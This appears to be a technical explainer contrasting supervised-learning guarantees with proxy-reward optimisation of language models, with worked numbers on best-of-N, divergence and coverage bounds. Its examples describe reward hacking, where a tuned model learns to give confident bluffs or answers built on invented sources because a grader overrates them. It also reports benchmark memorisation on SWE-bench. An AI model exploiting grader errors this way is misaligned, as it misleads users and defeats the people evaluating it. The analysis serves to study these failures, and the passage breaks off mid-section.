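# Minimising expected loss and optimising a proxy reward: what learning theory guarantees in each case

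## Two ways to state a learning problem

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a model fitted to a sample of data will perform on further data from the same source. Performance here means average loss, where a loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that act in an environment, receive a numerical reward for the results, and adjust their behaviour to raise the average reward. A reward is in effect a loss with its sign reversed, and the two fields share many tools. But the guarantees of statistical learning theory do not automatically apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent's behaviour helps determine which situations it meets, and so which data the average is taken over.

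Developers of language models solve both problems, one after the other. In the usual procedure, described in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to raise the reward model's scores. The running example is a simplified version of this procedure. Suppose that staff at a company mark several thousand answers to customers' questions from 0 to 10. Engineers fit one model, the grader, to predict the marks. They then tune another model, the writer, to produce answers for which the grader predicts high marks.

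### Expected loss on a fixed distribution

Let z stand for one example, here an answer together with the mark that a person gave it. A probability distribution D describes the source of the examples by giving the probability of each one. The grader contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ, and loss(θ, z) measures the error of the grader with parameters θ on the example z. Squared error is a common choice: if the human mark is 8, a prediction of 7 costs 1 and a prediction of 5 costs 9. The *expected loss*, which textbooks also call the risk, is the average over the source:

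R(θ) = E[ loss(θ, z) ], where z comes from D.

E is an average weighted by probability. The aim is to find a θ with low R(θ), meaning a grader that does well on new answers from D.

Nobody can compute R(θ), because D is unknown. A learner has only a sample of n examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the usual assumption that the examples are drawn independently from the same D. The *empirical loss* is the average loss on the sample. Suppose the staff gave four answers the marks 8, 2, 8 and 2, and the grader predicted 7, 3, 8 and 2. The squared errors are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the empirical loss is 0.5.

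Expected loss equals empirical loss plus the generalisation gap, which is defined as the difference between them. The identity is trivial, but it separates the empirical loss, which computation can make small, from the gap, which has to be addressed by theory. A small gap is worth little on its own. Suppose half the human marks are 8 and half are 2, and a grader returns 5 for every answer. Its squared error is 9 on each answer, so its empirical loss on any sample and its expected loss on D are both 9. The gap is zero even though the grader is useless.

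*Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the empirical loss a proxy for the expected loss. It is a relatively benign proxy because both averages use the same loss function and differ only through random sampling, whose effect on any one model shrinks as the sample grows. A learner that searches through many models needs a stronger property, uniform convergence, which means that the two losses are close for every model in the class at once. The measure of final success is the excess risk, which *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expected loss of the chosen model minus the lowest expected loss of any model in the class.

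All of this assumes that D is fixed. Real populations change over time and depend on social context, and a fair sample of them can be hard to get. The textbook acknowledges these problems but largely sets them aside, as is common in the field.

### Expected reward under a policy

The writer faces a different task. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the writer, the situation s is a question together with any earlier conversation, and the action a is an answer. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each pair. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines the *return* of a policy as its average reward over time, with successive steps weighted by 1−γ, (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on, which add up to 1. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later steps count.

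The same weights give the *occupancy measure* of the policy, μ(π). For each pair of situation and action, it is the total weight of the steps at which the policy is in that situation and takes that action, averaged over chance. The occupancy measure is a probability distribution, and the return is an ordinary average under it:

J(π) = E[ r(s, a) ], where (s, a) comes from μ(π).

Suppose the writer explains something to a customer over a long conversation, γ is one half, and the reward is 10 at every turn where the customer is still following and 0 otherwise. A policy that answers clearly keeps the customer following throughout, so its return is 10. A policy that gives a confusing first answer loses the customer from the second turn onwards. The first turn has a weight of one half and all the later turns together have the other half, so the return is 5. The reward function is the same for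 both policies, but the first policy puts all the weight on the reward value 10, while the second splits it equally between 10 and 0.

When each conversation is one question and one answer, γ is 0, and the occupancy measure of a question-answer pair is the question's frequency times the probability that the policy gives that answer. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that the usual training of chatbots on human feedback has essentially this form. The numerical cases below also have this form.

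### Where the parameter stands

In R(θ), the parameter appears only inside the loss, so a different grader makes different errors on the same answers, but the probability of each answer stays the same. In J(π), the policy appears only in the distribution, so changing the writer changes how likely each answer is but not its reward. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) draws the same contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct output.

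Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, call a parameter structural if it belongs to the function inside the average, and distributional if it belongs to the distribution. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats the distributional case as harder, because estimating the average requires sampling from the distribution, and it is not clear how to differentiate with respect to a parameter involved in the sampling. This difficulty of calculation has good solutions. Mohamed and colleagues survey several, including the estimator behind the policy gradient, a standard way of training agents.

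Learning from reward also poses a statistical difficulty. With a thousand marked answers, engineers can compute the empirical loss of any number of graders. The same answers give a direct estimate of the return of only one policy, the one that produced them. To evaluate any other policy, the engineers must collect new answers or reweight the old ones by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and reweighting cannot account for answers the old policy never produced. The problem recurs at every training update. As Wang and colleagues point out, episodes from earlier policies shape the current policy, which then generates the next episodes, so there is no easy way to split the data into a training set and a test set.

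The contrast depends partly on how one states the problem. Suppose the writer picks its answer by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and looking up the answer that its probabilities assign to u. The average reward is then an average over u, whose distribution never changes, and the policy affects only the function being averaged. Wang and colleagues use this reparameterisation trick to prove bounds like those in supervised learning for a class of reinforcement learning problems. Their proofs require smoothness, meaning that a small change in a situation or an action has only a limited effect on what follows.

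This is a real qualification, but it concerns the gap between average reward on the training episodes and expected reward. The analysis takes the reward function as given and does not address whether it is the right one. However the average is written, the reward's error on an answer counts for more when the policy favours that answer.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The *true reward* is the score that expresses what the designer wants, and usually nobody can observe it in full. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives agreement with human preferences and the correctness of a mathematical proof as examples. The *proxy reward* is the score that the optimiser uses instead to select a policy, which the designer still judges by the true reward. In the running example, the proxy is the grader's mark, and the true reward is the mark that a careful person would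 give after checking every claim in the answer.

The *reference policy* is the writer before any tuning, whose answers the staff marked. Say that it gives three sorts of answer to a certain question:

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Grader's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 8 | 8 |
| Plainly wrong | 0.39 | 2 | 2 |
| Confident bluff | 0.01 | 0 | 10 |

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by its expected squared error on answers from the reference policy. This grader is exactly right on 99% of those answers and wrong by ten marks on the other 1%, so its expected squared error is 0.01 × 10² = 1. An error of one mark on every answer would give the same figure. The reference policy's true return is 0.60 × 8 + 0.39 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 5.58, and the grader's marks give 5.68. Anyone who compared these two averages would think the grader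 was accurate. Yet the policy with the highest proxy reward always bluffs, and it gets 10 from the grader and a true reward of 0.

*Regret* is the true reward of the best policy considered minus the true reward of the policy obtained. The best policy here always answers correctly and earns 8, so the reference policy has a regret of 2.42 and the constant bluffer a regret of 8. Huang and colleagues allow comparison with any policy that has high reward, not only the best one. Regret has the same form as excess risk, but the optimiser works with different information. A learner that minimises empirical loss uses a sample of the same loss it will be judged on, whereas the tuned writer is judged on a true reward that was not used directly in tuning.

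The simplest optimiser, *best-of-N*, draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one the grader marks highest. The writer's parameters stay the same, but the procedure is a new policy because it changes the probabilities of the answers. With N = 2, the result is plainly wrong only when both draws are plainly wrong, which has probability 0.39², or about 0.15. It is a bluff when at least one draw is a bluff, which has probability 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. Correct answers make up the remaining 0.83, and the true return rises from 5.58 to 6.93.

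With N = 100, the chance of at least one bluff among the draws is about 0.63. The return measured by the grader's marks rises to 9.27, while the true return drops to 2.93, well below that of the untuned writer. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from.

### Distance from the reference policy

The grader learned from the reference policy's answers, so it matters how far a tuned policy has moved from them. Two measures of this distance are common in the literature, and both use the ratio of an answer's probability under the tuned policy to its probability under the reference policy. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average natural logarithm of that ratio over the tuned policy's answers. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average ratio over the same answers, minus one. Both are zero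 when the policies are identical.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes a case small enough to work by hand. A model has two possible answers, each with probability ½, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-2 returns the lower-reward answer only if both draws produce it, so that answer's probability falls to ¼ and the other's rises to ¾. The ratios of new to original probabilities are ½ and 3/2. The KL divergence is ¼ log ½ + ¾ log 3/2, or about 0.13, and the chi-squared divergence is ¼ × ½ + ¾ × 3/2 − 1 = 0.25.

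Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N−1)/N, which is 0.19 for N = 2. Earlier work commonly treated this bound as the exact value, but it is sometimes a poor estimate. In the two-answer case, the true value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the N draws, as one would expect with long texts.

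Mroueh extends the bound to other divergences, under a condition on how rewards relate to answers. For chi-squared the bound is (N−1)²/(2N−1). At N = 100 the bounds are 3.6 for KL and 49 for chi-squared, and at N = 1,000 they are 5.9 and 499. They differ so much because KL takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. If the tuned policy gives an answer a hundred times as often as the reference policy, that answer counts as 4.6 in the KL average and 100 in the chi-squared average. Chi-squared therefore gives more weight to a rare answer that tuning has made common.

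For the grader and the writer, the figures come out as follows.

| Policy | Return by the grader's marks | True return | Regret | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.68 | 5.58 | 2.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 7.13 | 6.93 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.27 | 2.93 | 5.07 | 2.45 | 39.4 |
| Always bluff | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4.61 | 99 |
| Always correct | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

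The best policy is much closer to the reference policy than best-of-100 is, because correct answers were already common. But the grader's marks don't identify it as the best, because a bluff scores higher. The coverage coefficient, which is the chi-squared divergence plus one, determines how much regret a given error in the grader can cause. It is 1.67 for the policy that is always correct and 100 for the one that always bluffs.

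### What determines the data

Some of the guarantees of supervised learning also apply within reinforcement learning when the grader that supplies the reward is itself trained by supervised learning. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the standard recipe, in which people annotate the outputs of an initial policy and an algorithm then fits a reward function to the annotations by minimising a loss. On answers from that initial policy, the theory of expected loss applies to the grader as it would to any other predictor. The grader's rare errors become harmful when an optimiser starts to select answers by their scores.

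Reinforcement learning does not always involve a doubtful proxy. In a board game, the designer wants the program to win, and the rules specify who has won. The policy still determines which positions occur, but there is no gap between the proxy and the true reward for an optimiser to exploit. Mohamed and colleagues also find distributional parameters outside reinforcement learning, in the pricing of financial options and in queueing theory.

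A model trained purely to predict can change its data as well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video service whose model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The service displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic on a road can instead make itself wrong, because drivers move to that road and fill it up. Rodemann and colleagues study job centres that use predicted risk of long-term unemployment to decide who gets a place on a training course. If the course works, a person with a high predicted risk finds a job sooner, and the prediction looks worse because the centre acted on it.

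In such cases the distribution D(θ) depends on the deployed model. The expected loss on this distribution, called the performative risk, therefore depends on θ through both the loss function and the distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a model can reach a low loss either by fitting the data as they are or by steering them towards something easier to predict.

The value of a guarantee therefore depends on what determines the data. In the classical case, the data are fixed regardless of what the learner does. An optimiser with a proxy reward chooses its outputs, and so determines where the proxy's errors matter. An intermediate case is a predictor that only minimises a loss but changes the distribution of its next examples once people act on its predictions.

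## Why fitting a sample and a substitute loss usually works

Supervised learning also optimises proxies. It minimises empirical loss instead of expected loss, often uses a loss chosen because it is easy to minimise, and compares predictions with recorded labels that may differ from what the engineers intended. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, optimising the first two proxies hard does little harm. No comparable theorem covers the labels, although a fixed distribution also limits the damage from optimising against them.

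To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the grader now only sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Its loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Its expected loss is its error rate on answers from D, and its empirical loss is the fraction of the sample it gets wrong.

### From one model to a million

Take a single grader, fixed before anyone draws the sample. Each example is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "mistake" with a probability equal to the expected loss. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the fraction of mistakes in n tosses is far from that probability:

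P( |empirical loss − expected loss| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.03, the right-hand side is about 3 in 100 million.

Training, however, uses the sample to choose the grader. *ERM with finite hypothesis classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explains that this choice depends on all the examples together, so the chosen model's losses on them are no longer independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. The usual solution is to bound the probability that any model in the class has an empirical loss far from its expected loss. Ng's *CS229 Lecture notes* do this with the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a class H of |H| models, the probability that at least one has an empirical loss more than ε from its expected loss is at most 2|H| exp(−2ε²n). For a million models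 and the numbers above, this bound is about 3%.

Setting this expression equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound:

ε = sqrt( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

Uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two losses are within a margin ε of each other for every model at once. For a million models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithms are 13.8 and 3.7, and ε is about 0.03. For one fixed model it would be 0.014, so having a million models only about doubles the margin. A billion would raise it to 0.035. The margin grows in proportion to the range of the loss. The original grader's squared error could be as high as 100, so its margin would be 3 instead of 0.03.

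Uniform convergence matters because of a short argument about any proxy that is within ε of its target for every candidate. Let ĥ be the candidate with the lowest proxy loss and h* the one with the lowest target loss. Then

target(ĥ) ≤ proxy(ĥ) + ε ≤ proxy(h*) + ε

≤ target(h*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is close to the target, and the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest proxy loss. In the example, the grader with the fewest mistakes on the sample has an error rate at most 6 percentage points above that of the best grader in the class. A more thorough search cannot raise this limit, because it already covers every model the search could find.

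The same argument applies to rewards, with the signs reversed, but the proxy reward must be close to the true reward for every candidate. The original grader fails this condition because its marks are 10 points off for the policy that always bluffs. The argument then guarantees only that the chosen policy is within 20 points of the best one, which is true of any policy on a ten-point scale.

### Overfitting as Goodhart's law

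A model overfits when it matches chance patterns in the sample that do not recur in new data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a measure tends to break its link with the goal. Here the measure is the score on the sample and the goal is the score on unseen data.

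Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this mechanism regressional in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, choosing a high value of the measure tends to select high noise along with a high value of the goal. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* connects this with the optimizer's curse in decision analysis. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is probably overrated, and its average error grows with the number of options.

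For a sample of independent examples, this growth is slow. Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer the same 10,000 two-way questions by flipping independent coins. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its measured accuracy typically differs from that by about half a point. On average, the best of k such classifiers beats 50% by at most sqrt(ln k / (2n)) on n questions, which is 1.9 points here. A normal approximation puts the average lead at about 1.6 points. With a million classifiers, the upper limit would be only 2.6 points. On fresh questions, the winner's expected accuracy is 50%.

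Each example contributes at most 1/n to the average loss, and large errors in the average are exponentially rare, so an optimiser can exploit sampling noise only a little. It can exploit a proxy more if the proxy's errors can be very large.

### What capacity bounds leave unexplained

A class of a million models is tiny by modern standards. Every network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, so the bound applies in principle, but it is weak. In Sutherland's calculation, there are 2 to the power of 800 million possible networks that take up 100 megabytes. The bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee an error rate within 20 percentage points of the best, with a probability of only one half. The requirement is so large partly because the union bound treats two networks as unrelated even if they differ only slightly in one parameter.

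Classical theory improves on counting the hypotheses in a class by measuring how flexibly the class can label examples. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they cannot split any set of four points in every way. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, although there are infinitely many lines. Uniform convergence holds for any class with a finite VC dimension, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. Ng notes that for most classes the VC dimension is itself roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which suggests that the number of examples a model needs is also roughly proportional to its number of parameters.

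Large neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment that shows why this is hard to explain. The researchers replaced the labels of a set of training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them with the same training settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, although nothing learned from such labels can help on new images. The same networks have low test error when trained on the real labels.

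A capacity bound that depends only on the class and the images gives the same margin for real and random labels. That margin has to be wide enough to allow for total failure on random labels, so the bound cannot explain success on real ones. The networks fitted the random labels, so training does not confine them to some simpler effective class, a possibility that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers. Regularisers, which engineers add to discourage complicated solutions, do not explain the result either, since test accuracy on natural images is only slightly worse without them.

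In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases in which even a much narrower class does not help. They kept only the classifiers that gradient descent, the standard training method, produces, all of which had test errors below some small ε. Uniform convergence over this set still gave a margin larger than 1 − ε. Since every classifier in the set has a low expected error, a gap that wide can only come from one that does badly on some unlucky sample but well in general. This gap is harmless, but a two-sided bound has to allow for it. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), these results do not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

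Other bounds do better because they do not treat all models alike. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends one that assigns each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so a model with a large weight gets a narrow margin however big the class is. If short descriptions receive large weights, the margin is narrower for trained networks that can be compressed further. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on a million examples, the margin is about 6 points at 95% confidence, regardless of its number of parameters. A network that has memorised random labels does not compress well, so its margin is wide.

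Wilson concludes that established theory can describe the behaviour of large networks. But the guarantees for language models are still loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound of 13.6 bits on the loss of Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Its measured loss is 6.4 bits, and random guessing would give 18.0. For the smaller GPT-2, the bound is 14.8 bits, against 15.6 for guessing, and with fewer calibration examples the bound is worse than guessing. These bounds show that a model has learned something, but they are far from explaining how well it performs.

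### Test sets, reused and leaked

In practice, engineers rely less on these bounds than on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. The model is fixed before it is tested, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, however large the model is. According to *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most 0.39 with 10 test examples, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000, each at 95% confidence.

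Researchers often use one test set for years and base new models on those that scored well on it. If they fixed the list of models in advance, the finite-class bound would cover it, with |H| as the length of the list. But the scores influence which models come next, so this calculation no longer applies, and some of the apparent progress may be luck on particular test items.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether repeated use of the same test images had inflated reported accuracy. They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But improvements from one model to another were larger on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have been smaller if reuse had caused the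 drop. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy to the new images being slightly harder. This suggests that repeatedly selecting models on the same test images did less damage than a small change in the distribution.

Leakage is a more serious problem. If test items enter the training data, the model is no longer independent of them, and a high score may reflect memorisation. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified has this weakness. Its 500 tasks come from public software projects, and in each one a model must fix a described fault so that the code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used one model to probe three others for memorised material from the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini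 3 Flash returned parts of the description and the fix word for word.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility of a strategic motive, since leaked items can make rivals look better, but OpenAI's own model had also memorised answers. The probing was designed to draw out memorised material, so it shows that leakage occurred but not how much it raised any score.

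### A loss that is easier to minimise

So far the proxy and the target have differed only in the examples, but in practice the loss function often differs too. An error rate changes in jumps, because a small adjustment to a parameter usually alters no prediction, and finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally infeasible for many classes of model. Engineers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, which changes smoothly with the model's scores. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) showed in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* when this leads to a low error rate.

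Let the label Y be +1 for an acceptable answer and −1 for an unacceptable one. The classifier returns a score f, and the sign of f is its prediction. The excess error is its error rate minus the lowest that any function could achieve, and the excess surrogate loss has the same definition with the surrogate in place of the error rate. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for every distribution and every classifier,

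ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

where the function ψ depends only on the surrogate. For the squared loss (Y − f)², ψ(t) is t², so the excess error is at most the square root of the excess squared loss.

Suppose that 80% of answers of one kind are acceptable, and that acceptable answers are labelled 1 and the rest −1. The score with the lowest expected squared loss is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, with a loss of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. A negative score gives the wrong prediction and has an expected squared loss of more than 1, so its excess loss is more than 0.36. The wrong prediction errs on 80% of these answers instead of 20%, so its excess error is 0.6, and the square of that is 0.36. The square of the excess error is therefore at most the excess squared loss, and this is true for any percentage. It also holds on average over different kinds of answer, because the square of an average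 is never more than the average of the squares.

An excess squared loss of 0.01 therefore means at most 10 percentage points of excess error, and 0.0001 means at most 1. The excess error goes to zero as the excess squared loss does.

Not every plausible surrogate has this property. A score with the wrong sign must always have a higher expected loss than the best score, a condition Bartlett and colleagues call classification calibration. One of their counterexamples is a loss that falls steadily as the score moves towards the correct label, but has a corner at zero. Under that loss, the best score is zero both for an answer that is 60% likely to be acceptable and for one that is 40% likely to be, so a learner could minimise the surrogate perfectly and still be unable to tell them apart. Convex losses, which curve upwards or are straight, meet the condition if and only if they have no corner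 at zero and slope downwards there.

The theorem compares the classifier with the best function of any kind, so if the model class is too limited to reach a low excess surrogate loss, the bound on excess error remains large. Both losses must also refer to the same distribution and labels.

### When the recorded label is wrong

A label records what a person wrote down or what a test returned. If hurried staff accept confident bluffs, a grader that fits their labels perfectly will accept bluffs too. Training on more data of the same kind will only make the grader reproduce the mistake more exactly. Calibration theorems don't help either, because they take the labels as given, and the error is in the labels.

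The SWE-bench audit shows how common such errors can be, even after careful checking. Three experts had reviewed each of the 500 tasks before OpenAI published them. The company later re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found material flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one case, they required a function with a particular name, so many correct solutions failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The audit covered only difficult tasks, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but 82 flawed tasks are still 16% of the total. By comparison, the best score had risen by only six points in the preceding six months.

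OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes, which is the more worrying kind of error when a model trains to pass them.

Supervised learning nevertheless has some protection against bad labels. Suppose the recorded label differs from the intended one on 5% of answers from D. Any grader's error rates on the two sets of labels then differ by at most 5 percentage points, because the labels disagree only on those answers. By the earlier argument with ε = 0.05, the grader with the lowest error on the recorded labels is at most 10 points worse on the intended labels than the best grader in the class. The 5% figure can't be estimated from the recorded labels alone,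 so someone has to check a sample of them independently.

This protection depends on the fixed distribution, under which no grader can make the mislabelled 5% count for more.

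## How a small average reward error can cause a large loss

Tuning a policy on the grader's marks can make the grader's mistakes count for more, and the coverage coefficient limits how much more.

### From average error to regret

For a single question, let Δ(a) be the distance between the grader's mark for answer a and that answer's true reward. Let ε² be the average of Δ(a)² over answers from the reference policy, which gives answer a with probability π_ref(a). A test on held-out answers from that policy would estimate ε².

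Under another policy π, the same errors occur with different frequencies. Write w(a) for the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a). The average error under π is then also an average over the reference policy's answers, with each error weighted by w:

E_π[ Δ(a) ] = E_ref[ w(a) Δ(a) ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the root-mean-square of one factor times the root-mean-square of the other. Hence

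E_π[ Δ(a) ] ≤ sqrt( E_ref[ w(a)² ] ) × sqrt( E_ref[ Δ(a)² ] ) = sqrt(C(π)) × ε.

The last step holds because the average of w² over the reference policy's answers equals the average of w over π's own answers, which is the coverage coefficient C(π). If π gives an answer that the reference policy never gives, C(π) is infinite and the inequality guarantees nothing.

The grader in the running example has ε = 1. The policy that always bluffs has C = 100, which limits its average error to 10, and its actual error is 10. Best-of-100 has C = 40.4, with a limit of 6.36 and an actual error of 6.34. For the policy that always answers correctly, the limit is 1.29 but the actual error is zero. The inequality is nearly exact when a policy weights answers in proportion to the grader's error on them, and loose when it gives more weight to answers that the grader marks correctly.

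A bound on regret follows in one more step. Let π* be a comparison policy and π̂ the policy that the optimiser chose. Write J for the average true reward and Ĵ for the average mark. The optimiser chose π̂ for its marks, so Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*), and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ]

≤ sqrt(C(π*)) × ε + sqrt(C(π̂)) × ε.

This is the 2ε argument from the previous section, except that each policy now has its own margin, which grows with its distance from the reference policy. The term for π* allows for good answers that the grader underrates, and the term for π̂ allows for bad answers that it overrates. For best-of-100 compared with the policy that always answers correctly, the bound is 7.65 and the actual regret is 5.07. The designer can keep the π* term small by comparing with a policy whose answers were already common. The π̂ term is harder to control, because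 the optimiser picks π̂ for its high marks.

Some of the error that ε measures has no effect on how policies are ranked. A grader that adds one mark to every answer also has ε = 1, but it ranks all policies correctly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the grader's average error on each question before measuring the error that remains. The resulting bounds use the standard deviation of the error, written γ here, in place of ε, and C − 1 in place of C.

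This also affects how engineers should fit a reward model. Lee and colleagues compared fitting individual scores with fitting the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, which cancels any shift common to both scores. They used stored answers from a three-billion-parameter Llama model and scores from three existing reward models. With 512 scored answers per question, fitting differences reduced regret by 10% to 24%. But in a synthetic test with no such shifts and few informative pairs, fitting individual scores gave lower regret.

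### One flawed answer in ten thousand

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Ordinary answers to a question have a true reward of 0.9, and the grader also gives them 0.9. One in 10,000 answers from the reference policy relies on an invented source and has a true reward of 0, but the grader gives it 1.

The mean squared error is 1/10,000 × 1² = 0.0001, so ε = 0.01. A policy that always gives the flawed answer produces it 10,000 times as often as the reference policy, so its coverage coefficient is 10,000. The bound on its average error is sqrt(10,000) × 0.01 = 1, which equals the actual error, since the grader's mark is 1 and the true reward is 0. No policy has a higher proxy reward, so a thorough optimiser will choose this one, and its regret compared with always giving an ordinary answer is 0.9.

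A rarer flaw would be no safer against such an optimiser. If the flawed answer has probability p, then ε is sqrt(p) and the coverage coefficient of the policy that always gives that answer is 1/p. These cancel in the bound, which is 1 whatever p is. If p fell from one in ten thousand to one in a million, ε would be ten times smaller, but the worst policy would be just as bad.

The flaw is also hard to find by testing. A test set of 1,000 answers from the reference policy has about a 90% chance of containing no flawed answer, in which case the measured error is exactly zero.

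An optimiser that searches only a little may also miss the flawed answer. Like the bluff earlier, this answer wins best-of-N whenever it is among the N draws. The probability of this is about 1% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 10,000. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is at most N and its average error is at most sqrt(N) × ε, which is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000.

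### A loss that no algorithm can rule out

A better algorithm might seem able to avoid this loss, but Huang and colleagues prove that there is a limit. Consider any algorithm that can draw answers from the reference policy and see their probabilities and the grader's marks, but not their true rewards. Choose any number C* between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient possible. Then there exist a true reward, a grader with mean squared error ε², and a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C*, such that

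J(π*) − J(π̂) ≥ ¼ × sqrt(C* × ε²).

For C* = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.25.

In a simplified case, answers A and B each have a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, and the grader gives every answer 0. The true reward is 1 for either A or B and 0 for every other answer. The grader's ε is 0.01 whichever of the two is good. The algorithm receives the same information in both cases, so it must choose the same policy. That policy cannot give each of A and B more than half the time, so its true return is at most 0.5 in at least one case. A policy that always gives the good answer earns 1 and has a coverage coefficient of 10,000. More computation would not help, because the grader's scores contain no information about which answer is good.

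The proposition fixes the algorithm first, then chooses the true reward and the grader that are worst for it. It therefore rules out any general guarantee of a much smaller loss based on ε and C* alone. It does not predict the loss from a particular reward model, whose errors may fall on answers that no optimiser would favour. Nor does it imply that reward hacking is unavoidable. An algorithm that keeps the reference policy can have large regret relative to a good comparison policy, but it never does worse than the reference policy. The proposition also does not apply to engineers who collect new human marks on the tuned policy's answers, because those marks give them information that the algorithm lacks.

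Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality. They examined the scores that the reward model ArmoRM gave to many answers to a school mathematics problem. The highest-scoring answer was correct, so with enough draws best-of-N would always return a correct answer. This was only one problem, but it shows that a reward model can make many errors and still give a correct answer the highest score.

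### Covering one good policy or every policy

The upper bound on regret depends on the coverage of both the comparison policy and the chosen policy, whereas the lower bound depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy. Lee and colleagues show that the algorithm accounts for the difference.

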